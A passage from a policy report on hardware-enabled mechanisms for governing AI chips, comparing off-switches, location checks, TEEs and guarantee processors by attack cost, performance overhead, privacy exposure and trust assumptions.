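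Raising *F* is a much less reliable defence. If a better design makes the attack ten times as expensive to develop, unlocking 10,000 chips still costs only $10,500 each. To deter an attack of that size by raising *F* alone, the defender would have to push it above $195 million. For 100,000 chips, *F* would have to exceed $1.95 billion, nearly twice the budget of Petrie's main attacker. By contrast, an *m* above $20,000 deters a profit-seeking attacker at any scale.

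A low *m* should therefore worry regulators more than a dramatic break in a laboratory. A team that spends a year defeating one chip shows that someone can pay *F*, but the next chip may be almost as hard to defeat. A firmware flaw that owners can exploit with a download may attract less attention, but its *m* is close to zero. Defenders can fix some firmware flaws with an update, whereas a hardware flaw usually lasts as long as the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

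Defenders can also deter attacks with tamper evidence, which adds an expected penalty, *d*, to the cost of each chip, so that the attack pays only when *F*/*N* + *m* + *d* < *v*. This may deter a company that could lose its licence, but *d* may be close to zero for a state that has already decided to break a treaty openly. Defenders can also use several different protective designs, which forces the attacker to pay *F* for each. Delaying an attack also reduces its value. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of about three years, so an attack that takes 18 months to develop may miss half the value of the chips already in use.

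The inequality is a poor guide to states, because the *v* they place on a chip is not a market price. A government that believes a forbidden model would give it a military advantage may pay far more for a chip than any company would. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of violating a treaty by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. An *m* of $30,000 could be more than enough to deter smugglers, but it only multiplies the cost of a $20,000 chip by 2.5, which might barely hinder a determined state.

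### Where each design keeps its defences

The value of *m* depends largely on where a design's defences are and whether one successful attack can unlock many chips. The table compares the six designs on both points.

| Design | Where the defence sits | What could make *m* small |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A secret signing key in each chip | A quick, repeatable way to copy the keys |
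| TEE workload attestation | The protected area of the processor and its signing key | A stolen key that verifiers accept for many machines |
| Offline licensing | Firmware, a meter and stored licence records | A firmware flaw that needs no physical work |
| Bandwidth limit (fixed set) | The controls on the chip's fast links | A flaw common to all the links, or a way to join separate groups from outside |
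| Guarantee processor | One sealed enclosure around the chip and the processor | A repeatable way through the enclosure, or a flaw in the processor's code |
| Embedded off-switch | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Theft of the key that signs licences, or a back door in the chip's design |

The case for a high *m* is strongest for the off-switch, because the attacker must defeat most of its circuits on every chip. The main version of the circuit also holds no secret that an attacker could extract, since it needs only the authority's public key.

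Ansari objects that no single protective boundary surrounds the circuits, and that Petrie's allowance of about 40,000 transistors per circuit looks tight once designers add the protections that smart cards and payment terminals have needed. An H100 does seem to have room for larger circuits, though they would be harder to check. By Petrie's figures, 10,000 circuits of the original size would take up about 0.5% of the chip, so circuits three times as large would take up about 1.5%.

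Spreading out the circuits doesn't protect the off-switch against failures elsewhere. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences, so *m* would fall almost to zero without any attack on a chip. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. A back door in the design would be just as damaging. The proposed defence is to audit the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

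The guarantee processor concentrates its protection in one enclosure. Ansari considers this easier to harden than thousands of exposed circuits, but it creates a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to develop, but an attacker who opens one gains access to every chip inside. If opening a rack with 72 chips cost $1 million, *m* would be about $13,900, which is below the *v* of $20,000 in the earlier example. If each chip had its own equally strong enclosure, *m* would be the full $1 million.

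Reusing the performance counters already in the H100 would be the cheapest way to meter a chip's work. Ansari rates this as the weakest option against a hostile owner, because the counters were meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware. It might still be adequate for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* contrasts defences on the AI chip with defences in separate devices more broadly. When the same chip runs the AI and checks the rules, better security can slow the chip or delay its release, which gives manufacturers a reason to skimp on it. A separate device can be simpler, and its designers can concentrate on security. However, Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker may find it easier to disconnect an added device than to bypass one inside the chip. A separate device therefore needs an enclosure or inspections to keep it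 attached.

### What the broken TEEs do to the ratings

In 2025, researchers defeated the protections of commercial TEEs using cheap equipment and physical access to the machines. Ansari notes that such products generally do not promise to withstand physical attacks of any sophistication. O'Gara and colleagues had already warned that TEEs were not designed for untrusted operators or for use without inspections. Many HEMs would have to work under those conditions.

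The breaks make Ansari's first two tiers harder to tell apart. Ansari expects companies to rely mainly on software attacks, and richer, bolder groups to carry out physical ones. If the equipment is cheap, however, companies can afford physical attacks too. Fear of discovery might still deter them, but only if someone inspects the machines.

Commercial TEEs still exist and work as their makers intended, so Ansari can reasonably continue to rate the readiness of remote attestation with them as near-term. But that rating does not show that the attestation would withstand tampering by the chip's owner. A tamper-resistance rating that relies on today's TEEs should be low where the owner has unsupervised access, and can be higher where seals, cameras and random inspections protect the server.

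The damage also extends to location checks that rely on a TEE's signing key, which Ansari and IAPS both consider possible on the H100. For workload attestation, the worst case is that an attacker can use one stolen key to sign false reports for machines that never contained it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend a registry that links keys to chip ownership records. If verifiers accept each key for only one chip, an attacker has to steal a separate key for each chip whose reports they want to fake, which keeps *m* above zero.

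### Certificates and other yardsticks

Two established schemes grade resistance to tampering. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that perform cryptography, has four levels. For physical security, Level 1 requires little more than production-grade parts, and at Level 2 tampering must also leave visible evidence. A Level 3 device must also erase its unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover. A Level 4 device must also detect penetration from any direction and withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures.

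These levels distinguish revealing an attack from responding to one, but they suit AI chips poorly. The standard developed around small, cool devices, whereas an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat that must pass through the protective boundary. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending Levels 3 and 4 with requirements for high-performance chips and for resisting attacks that infer secrets from signals such as power use. The standard also focuses on erasing secrets, which may not stop a chip from computing.

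In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that reach the top level, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The two companies publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge how well these devices would resist an attack by a state.

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, come closer to an economic measure. Evaluators estimate an attack's difficulty from the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. In the version for smart cards, they score developing an attack separately from repeating it, much like *F* and *m*. But they then add the two scores together, so the total doesn't show whether an attack is hard to develop or hard to repeat. This may not matter much for smart cards,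 but evaluators of AI chips should report the two scores separately.

Certification also doesn't guarantee that hardware will resist tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a highly certified Intel security module that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020. The paper notes progress elsewhere. iPhones, for instance, are much harder to unlock than they were a decade ago. But it reports that leading hardware companies rarely ask outside experts to attack their products before release.

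The best evidence would come from paying people to attack the actual devices. Petrie and Aarne find it difficult to estimate the per-device cost to a state of defeating the best enclosures, and existing rewards are too small to help. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for even a critical hardware flaw, and Nvidia had no reward programme when the paper appeared in 2025. If nobody claims a $100,000 reward, *F* could still be $1 million or $100 million.

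CNAS has proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. If a large prize went unclaimed for years, that would be some evidence of a high *F*, at least for the researchers who tried. Organisers could offer a second prize for repeating a successful attack on a hundred chips, which would reveal much more about *m* than another demonstration on a single chip.

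## What does a mechanism cost in speed and money?

The only measured cost figures for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are for confidential computing, a mode in which a recent Nvidia chip works as a trusted execution environment (TEE) and encrypts the data it exchanges with other hardware. The other figures are estimates, mostly by the people who proposed the mechanisms.

A single grade for cost also combines expenses that behave very differently. The cost per chip is roughly

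*D*/*N* + *h* + *W*(*s* + *f*)

*D* is the cost, shared across *N* chips, of designing the mechanism and running any service it needs. *h* is the cost of extra circuits, parts and cooling for each chip. *W* is the value of the work a chip could do in its lifetime. The chip loses a share *s* of that work to slowdown and a share *f* to false alarms and harder repairs. A large *D* matters little once millions of chips carry the mechanism, but a slowdown costs owners in proportion to how much computing they do.

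### What a slowdown is worth

If an hour of one chip's time is worth $2, a cluster of 10,000 chips running all year does work worth 10,000 × 8,760 × $2, or about $175 million. A 1% slowdown wastes about $1.75 million of that, and a 5% slowdown about $8.8 million. These amounts scale directly with the hourly price.

Over a three-year working life, the losses come to about $530 and $2,600 per chip. If a chip costs $30,000, a 5% slowdown is like adding almost 9% to its price. That slowdown also slightly exceeds the 5% rise in costs that Petrie and Aarne guess developers might accept if regulations required it.

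### Running a location service

The cheapest proposal is software-based location verification, which IAPS expects to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In a footnote, IAPS bases this on what it calls extremely tentative estimates. Each server that times the chips' replies would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, and several dozen servers would probably be enough. At those prices, 50 servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, so the total is plausible, though the top of the range slightly exceeds it.

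The number of servers is the weakest part of the estimate. A later, unsigned outline from IAPS cites studies that achieved about 100 km precision with 80 servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. At the same prices, 450 servers would cost $3.4–10.1 million over three years. Showing that a chip is outside China often takes less precision, though the outline recommends especially dense coverage near borders such as the one between North and South Korea. If a million chips share the service, even $10 million is only $10 per chip.

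The prices per server exclude the chipmaker's firmware work and the staff who would follow up suspicious results. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the House version of the bill would cost the export-control agency $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each per year, to write regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

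The $12 million does not include what exporters would spend on the mechanisms, which CBO does not estimate because conditions attached to an export licence do not legally count as mandates. The House Rules Committee (2026) has posted an amendment, dated 28 June, that would order an official analysis of the potential costs of chip security mechanisms.

### Extra circuits and processors

In hardware, the off-switch mainly takes up space on the chip. Petrie starts from published circuits that check the necessary type of signature with fewer than 9,000 gates, the basic building blocks of digital logic. At about four transistors per gate, each of the off-switch's circuits needs up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Petrie treats this as the share of the chip's area, which is only roughly right because transistors are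 packed more densely in some parts of a chip than in others.

The signature check accounts for nearly all of the 40,000, so the extra protections that Ansari wants and the voltage-attack detectors and duplicate counters that Petrie recommends would add to that total. But even circuits ten times as large would fill only 5% of the chip. The off-switch's effect on speed is less certain, because the circuits sit on paths that the chip's data must take. Petrie suggests placing them where a short delay would not slow the chip, but nobody has built such a chip and measured its speed.

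Petrie and Aarne write that the guarantee processor should ideally be able to recheck the output of one of the 192 main computing units on a chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. That is about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. This figure is a performance target rather than a price, and it excludes the enclosure.

Developing a working system would cost an outside group an estimated $10–100 million. By the same estimates, the separate projects would take roughly 50–90 person-years in total, including 2–10 for a tamper-evident enclosure and 10–40 for designing the processor. Combining the parts would take further work. A budget of $100 million comes to $10,000 per chip in a trial with 10,000 chips, but only $100 per chip across a million. Development costs are therefore a reason for governments to fund the first version, but a weak argument against wide use.

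### Measured overheads of confidential computing

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing on a server with eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) chips. Both work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in reporting low figures, but they also report some very high ones. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) gives results for a single chip from the older Hopper generation. In the table, tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

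| Workload | Hardware | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 17.7% fewer tokens per second |
| Generating text, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 21.1% fewer tokens per second |
| Generating text, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
| Generating text, patched software | 1 B200 | About 1% fewer in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
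| Generating text, large model | 4 B200s | About 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Generating text, large model | 8 B200s | About 3% fewer tokens per second |
| Training, two models | 8 B200s | Each step takes 11–13% longer |
| Training with less precise, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Each step takes 24% longer |

Software explains much of the spread. With the standard software, the chip waited after every step while the server copied out the latest token. The patch moves this copying into the background so that the chip can start its next step. The patched tests also used a much larger model with longer steps, so a fixed delay would have slowed it proportionally less anyway. However, Asad and Grunseid also report that the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matches the speed without protection. The losses on the H100 fall between the patched and standard results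 for a single B200, so software may account for them as much as the older chip does.

A study that reports a single overhead for "TEEs" could therefore give almost any number from 1% to 39%. For the cluster in the earlier example, that range corresponds to losing between $1.75 million and $68 million a year.

### Why the overhead depends on the data that crosses the boundary

Confidential computing hardly slows the calculations inside a chip. Most of the slowdown occurs when commands or data cross the chip's boundary, because each crossing involves encryption.

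Each command from the server's main processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The delays added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, or about 50%. In another test, sending 181 commands one by one made each step 2.41 times as long, but bundling them reduced this to 1.04 times.

Traffic between chips adds a second cost. Encryption reduces the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, by about 10–18%, and small messages take about four times as long. If chips spend a share *c* of each step exchanging data, and bandwidth falls by a fraction *b*, the step grows by about

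*c* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

When *b* is 15%, a workload that spends 20% of its time on exchanges takes about 3.5% longer, and one that spends 70% takes about 12% longer.

Tests with long prompts show the same pattern. When two chips shared a calculation and had to exchange the results, the loss rose from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. With another model, each chip did this calculation alone, and the loss fell from 11% to 2% as the prompts grew. For that model, longer prompts gave each chip more work but required few additional exchanges.

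Training requires chips to exchange data constantly, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of its overhead to these exchanges. An 18% loss of bandwidth can't fully explain the 24% result, because even chips that did nothing except exchange data would take only about 22% longer. The delay to small messages, or some other source of overhead, must also contribute.

All these tests took place inside one server. The B200 results show that TEEs on AI chips can now support several chips at once within a server. In April 2026 Ansari had described the lack of such support as their central limitation. Between servers, however, confidential computing blocks direct transfers from one chip's memory to another's. The data must pass through the main processor at both ends, over an encrypted path that carried only about 10 gigabytes a second in the B200 tests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across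 servers, so an 11–13% increase in step time is probably too low an estimate for a large run on today's systems. Even a 13% increase would waste about $20 million of the example cluster's work each year.

The benchmarks also leave out the time needed to start a protected machine and produce an attestation. Nor do the percentages reflect that confidential computing disables some of the tools developers use to find slow code. Location verification only requires the chip to sign an occasional reply, so it should avoid most of these drawbacks if the chip can sign without running its whole workload in the protected mode.

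### Passing all data through a guarantee processor

A guarantee processor could also sit at the chip's boundary and encrypt everything that passes. Petrie and Aarne estimated the work involved by assuming 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. NVLink on an H100 carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second, so encrypting all NVLink traffic would take

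(900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75) / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. The same method gives about 11% for traffic between the chip and its memory, and 0.5% for the slower connection to the rest of the server.

These percentages show how much work the encryption requires, not how much slower the chip would become. A dedicated circuit could do the work and leave the chip free to compute, but the Blackwell measurements suggest that owners would then lose bandwidth and wait longer for messages.

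Ansari says that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance is lost when all the chip's data passes through the processor. This rough estimate from a year earlier does address it, but only for encryption. It leaves out the delay while the processor inspects the data, which could matter more in training, where one late message can hold up many chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that logging a chip's operations would produce 10 kilobytes of records a second. If every guarantee processor kept the full log of a 100,000-chip cluster, each would have to store a gigabyte every second, so the processors would need to share or summarise the records. To reduce the work of encryption, the processors could authenticate only a random sample of messages, but the traffic would then no longer be secret, and an attacker would have some chance of altering a message unnoticed.

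### Cooling and repairs

An enclosure is harder to design because it must let the chip's heat out. If the wall runs between the chip and the cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds both, air or liquid must pass through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any direct line of sight, or a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to another loop at the wall. They do not estimate the cost of either option.

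Repairs are harder because the enclosure should stay closed for security. Owners could seal in spare chips to replace those that fail. At $30,000 per chip, two spares for every 72 working chips would add about $830 per working chip, which is more than a 1% slowdown would cost over three years. Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips.

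Even without an enclosure, a fixed-set bandwidth limit could also complicate repairs, because a replacement chip from outside the approved group could not use the fast links until someone authorised it.

### False alarms

Large clusters already stop often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would stop about 5.4 times a day. The tamper sensor described earlier, with one false alarm per chip every ten years, would add 2.7 stops a day, a 50% increase.

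If each false alarm takes up 30 minutes of the whole cluster's time while it restarts and repeats lost work, a thousand alarms a year would waste 500 hours. That is 5.7% of the cluster's time, worth $10 million in the earlier example. A sensor that seems very reliable on one chip could therefore waste more computing time than a 5% slowdown. Keeping the loss below 1% would require each chip to average no more than one false alarm every 57 years. The loss also grows with the number of chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips with the original alarm rate per chip would lose more than half its time, unless the software could continue without the affected chip.

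Petrie and Aarne ask for false alarms to be rare but do not set a maximum rate. The maximum should be much lower for a tamper-responsive device that permanently disables its chip. With such devices on 10,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every ten years would destroy 1,000 chips a year, which would cost $30 million to replace.

A mechanism can also wrongly flag permitted work. Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. If permitted work fails an automated check, the developer may be unwilling to reveal that work to prove compliance. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show that the check makes the same mistake on a different, harmless workload, but preparing that demonstration would take time. False alarms about location are easier to handle because the chip can keep working while the servers repeat their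 measurements. The IAPS outline recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

With licensing, a chip may stop just because its next licence is late. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) recommends storing several licences on the chip to prevent this. That would not work for the main version of the off-switch, because its licences must match random numbers that its circuits generate after the chip powers on. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would cover a network failure but not a loss of power. If each of the cluster's 5.4 daily stops involved switching a chip off and on, and the new licences took ten minutes to arrive, the cluster would spend nearly 4% of its time waiting for them.

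## What does a mechanism reveal about the chip's user?

Chip owners may object more to what a mechanism discloses than to its cost. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry about revealing trade secrets, and governments about revealing their military uses of AI. They add that leaks could intensify an AI race. Developers can copy a rival's breakthrough if they learn of it, and the fear of leaks alone gives them a reason to hurry.

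### Rating the exposure

The number of bytes that leave a chip is a poor measure of privacy. The off-switch's licence requests take up about 10 kilobytes, but they contain mostly random numbers. A sentence stating how long a training run lasted and how many chips it used would be much shorter but far more useful to a competitor.

A fuller rating would record what data leave the chip, how precise they are, who receives them and how long the recipients keep them. It would also record which of three kinds of information the recipients could infer. *Hardware* facts describe the chip itself, such as its identity, firmware or rough location. *Usage* facts describe how much computing the owner does and of what type. *Content* means code, training data or a model's parameters.

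An assessment should list separately what a mechanism could reveal after an update. That depends on what the mechanism can read and whether the owner can refuse the update. Petrie and Aarne report that one small processor on Nvidia's chips apparently has access to everything on the chip, including its memory controllers. Firmware running there could disclose far more than a location check requires. Owners may also find it hard to refuse an update. Offline licensing would require them to keep updating their chips, which CNAS lists as a benefit because updates close security holes. An authority could use the same requirement to make owners accept new reporting.

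| Design | What leaves the chip | Who receives it | What they learn | What an update could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signed replies and a network address | Server operators, then an exporter or regulator | Hardware | Usage or content, if the firmware can read them |
| TEE workload attestation | A signed statement about a job | A regulator or other verifier | Usage or content, as far as the statement goes | More detailed statements |
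| Offline licensing | Requests for new licences | The licence issuer | Usage | Finer readings from the meter |
| Bandwidth limit (fixed set) | Little, once the group is approved | Whoever approves the group | Hardware | Traffic volumes, if the chip meters them |
| Guarantee processor | A signed certificate | Whoever the owner shows it to | One result about usage or content | Any content the processor can read |
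| Embedded off-switch | Random numbers, sent with licence requests | The licence authority | Usage | Very little, since the circuits are fixed at manufacture |

The table leaves out retention, which depends on the recipient's rules rather than on the chip.

### What a timed reply gives away

The reply time shows roughly what region a chip is in, but not its address. In the earlier example, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server, because light travels 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. A circle with that radius covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India.

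More servers narrow the region, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. Suppose two servers, one 1,800 km east of the other, each receive a reply after 10 milliseconds. Their 1,000 km circles overlap in a strip 200 km wide and about 870 km long, with less than 4% of the area of one circle. Two more servers with the same reply time, 900 km north and south of the strip's centre, would reduce the overlap to a rough square about 200 km across.

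Real connections take detours, which make a chip look farther away than it is. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. Detours make the estimate of the chip's location less precise, which helps privacy but can also stop an honest owner from proving that the chip is in a permitted country. After some experiments with real response times, IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps more than half the time, if distance limits are based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

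Operators therefore have a reason to collect more data. In an unsigned design outline that builds on the IAPS report, the first server passes the chip's network address to other servers, which take their own measurements. Investigators can then compare suspicious results with address databases and ask internet providers about their networks. Each step shares data with another party or creates another record. Owners must also let the servers' signals through their firewalls, which is hard to do while keeping a data centre offline.

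Location estimates can become more precise without any change to the chip. IAPS cites a method with a median error below 10 km where servers are dense, and says that detecting large clusters would require a resolution of no more than several kilometres. Few sites within such a small area could house thousands of AI chips, so an estimate that precise may be enough to identify the site. IAPS mentions the privacy drawback only in a footnote.

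However, the regulator may already have the chip's address. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a central registry in which owners register chips at specific locations. The timing check would then do little more than confirm the registered location, and the registry would expose more because it links chips to owners. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose could also give each chip an identity that its owner can't easily change.

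The final report can be much less precise than the measurements behind it. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to control chips through mobile networks, schemes based on timing servers report only whether a chip is inside or outside its authorised region. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes a way to prove that a workload is within a region. But the operator of the timing servers, which would be Nvidia in the system it is developing, still sees the response times.

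Tao Burga of IFP told AI Frontiers that a timing check would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip. This is almost right, but a chip can reply only while it is switched on and connected, so frequent checks would show when it was available for use.

### Licences, meters and logs

A licence issuer learns about usage even if the chip never reports on its work. Suppose each licence covers 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and 10,000 chips each use up three licences in three months. The issuer can calculate that the owner has performed 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough to train a model at three times the EU's threshold. If the chips all request new licences at about the same time, they were probably working on the same job. Larger licences would make these inferences less precise, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer.

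Workload classification reveals more about the user. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the largest training runs can be recognised by the number of chips, their steady use near full speed, and communication patterns that reflect how the work is divided. The patterns that could help a regulator spot a training run could also show a competitor how the developer organises it. Petrie and Aarne think that combined measurements might also show whether a workload involves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

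Simpler records reveal less. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would protect trade secrets better than classification, but it could not distinguish training from other heavy use.

Logs of a training run can reveal the most. In one version that Petrie and Aarne describe, the hardware records the chip's memory at random moments and securely stores a hash (a short value computed from the contents) of each snapshot. The hashes reveal almost nothing by themselves. But in an audit, the developer must hand over the matching snapshots, plus the code and data that explain how the model changed between them. The auditor could then have both the model and the information needed to train it.

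Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to limit the damage if logs leak. Developers could keep the logs on site and hand them over only if an incident made them necessary, as with an aircraft's black box, or regulators could receive them after a delay, when the secrets would be less valuable. But Petrie and Aarne also suggest rescanning old logs with improved software to find violations that earlier checks missed. Rescanning would deter cheating only if someone kept the logs, so keeping them longer would improve enforcement but also prolong the risk of a leak.

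### Releasing only a yes or a no

A TEE or guarantee processor could check the developer's records in place, so the developer wouldn't have to hand them over. The two sides agree on a rule and on the code that tests it. The protected processor then runs that code on the workload's data and signs a certificate that shows only whether the workload passed. The owner can choose whom to show it to. When the check tests a model's abilities, the processor can hide the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, so the developer can't train the model to pass them.

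This works only if the processor gets complete and truthful data. Petrie and Aarne note that each chip in a large job may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the check has to follow data between chips. The code must also have no other way to send information out, even through its timing or power use, and both sides must be able to confirm which code is running. Finally, the hardware has to keep out attackers with physical access, which today's TEEs do not reliably do.

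Even a sound certificate can reveal too much about the chip's user. Petrie and Aarne propose counting a training run's operations with a log that travels with the data and lists how much work each contributing chip has done. The list prevents double counting, but a certificate that included it would reveal the size of the cluster and how the developer spread the work. The processor could instead add up the figures internally and report only whether the total was under the limit, but then anyone who later combined the results of two jobs would risk counting some work twice.

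A regulator can also extract detail by asking repeated questions. Suppose it may ask whether a training run used more than *X* operations, for any *X* it chooses. If the true figure is between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>, ten well-chosen questions are enough to find it to within 1%. Yes-or-no answers therefore protect privacy only if something limits which questions the regulator can ask and how often. With a guarantee processor, the requirement that several parties approve new rules could provide that limit.

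### The Clipper chip and the Secure Enclave

CNAS's 2024 working paper uses two products to show how much HEMs can differ. The first is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment. Its back door let government agencies access voice messages once they had established their authority to do so. O'Gara and colleagues attribute the chip's failure to privacy concerns and to technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks. The second, Apple's Secure Enclave, is a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run, which also helps deter theft.

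The Clipper chip and the Secure Enclave are both hardware that enforces a policy. The Clipper chip exposed content in full to government agencies, and potentially to anyone else who could exploit the back door, whereas the Secure Enclave can do its job without giving any outsider the owner's messages or files. A buyer who knows only that something is an HEM therefore knows very little about what it discloses.

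Critics have compared location verification to the Clipper chip, according to AI Frontiers. The comparison is weak in terms of the data disclosed, because a timed reply contains no messages, code or model. It is much stronger for a system that gives officials access to memory snapshots, or one that an authority could update to give that access. The Secure Enclave is also an inexact parallel for location verification, because it mainly protects the device's owner, while a location check gives someone else information about the owner.

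### Does stronger verification always cost privacy?

*Verification for International AI Governance* identifies a trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A state may believe that revealing enough to prove its compliance would make it less secure. O'Gara and colleagues see a similar problem inside the chip, where giving a monitor access to more of the chip's resources raises the risk of unintended leaks.

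Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of ten ways to verify compliance with export controls partly fit this pattern. They rate on-site inspection "high" for effectiveness, but it is the only method they call invasive, and both methods they rate "low" for effectiveness are non-invasive. However, they also rate timed location checks as highly effective and non-invasive, which is better than video inspections on both counts. Their invasiveness scale measures the access a method requires, not the data it discloses, and they count even checks on a customer's hidden owners as non-invasive. The rating for location checks still makes sense, because evidence of whether a chip has left a country need not include anything about the owner's work.

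Stronger hardware can also reduce the need for disclosure. Scher and Thiergart argue that strong guarantee processors would make location verification unnecessary, because authorities could trust the chips to follow the rules wherever they were. For checks that require sensitive content, *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running software in a data centre that both sides have verified, so that it could examine one side's records without showing them to the other.

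Stronger verification therefore does not always reduce privacy. A more detailed check needs access to more information, but that information can stay inside a protected boundary. If the boundary fails, the exposure depends on the mechanism. An attacker who takes over a timing server learns roughly where some chips are, while one who breaks into a guarantee processor might obtain a model.

For now, the trade-off is hard to avoid in detailed checks on large training runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. A government that wants to run these checks sooner will probably have to ask developers for records they would rather keep secret.

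## Who has to trust whom?

Every HEM depends on the people who design the chip, manufacture it, hold the keys, run any servers, set the rules and audit the results. To list a mechanism's trust assumptions, an assessor can ask who could copy each secret, who could forge or withhold each message, and who could later change the firmware or the rules.

Each party can fail by letting a violation pass, which harms the regulator, or by exposing or stopping lawful work, which harms the chip's owner. A party can also fail without being dishonest. Rohlf (2024), a critic of HEMs, expects hostile states to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who write it. An intruder who succeeded could do as much damage as a corrupt designer.

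### A US regulator and its exporters

Suppose a US agency relies on an American exporter to keep chips from prohibited recipients. The table shows what each party could do if it cheated or an intruder took control of it.

| Party | Location verification | Offline licensing | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Leave a way to copy signing keys to another machine | Leave a way around the meter | Leave a way around the checks |
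| Factory | Keep copies of the keys and sell them to smugglers | Make extra chips without a working meter | Fit processors or seals that do not work |
| Key holder | Vouch for keys that belong to no real chip | Issue unlimited licences | Sign false certificates or lax rules |
| Server operator | Record false reply times to clear a smuggled chip | Deliver licences late and stop lawful work | Hold back rule updates |
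| Rule-setter | Draw the permitted area too widely or too narrowly | Refuse licences to lawful buyers | Write rules that favour some companies |
| Auditor | Ignore suspicious readings | Overlook altered meters | Overlook a back door or a broken seal |

One company may appear in several rows. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips, installs their keys and supplies software that checks their location. It also visits customers after shipment to confirm that its products are where they should be. These visits are useful, but they are not independent evidence if the worry is that Nvidia itself has failed. An outside inspector would add more assurance than another check by Nvidia.

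A US agency can tolerate this concentration because it can demand the company's records and penalise it. But foreign intelligence services may still target an honest company. Evertiq's *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by foreign intelligence* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into the matter. The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

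The agency also depends on the designer to tell it what is possible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could of course implement location checks. A trade association that includes Nvidia had publicly called a proposed mandate "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so Foster's account is unconfirmed. An agency without its own engineers would struggle to tell which version was right.

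### Two rival states

Suppose state B runs chips that a company in state A designed, and both states have agreed to limit AI training. Each state must consider what the other could force a party to do.

| Party | Location verification | Offline licensing | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, in A | Hide a function that sends A more than a location | Hide a command that stops B's chips despite valid licences | Hide a flaw that exposes B's models or exempts A's chips |
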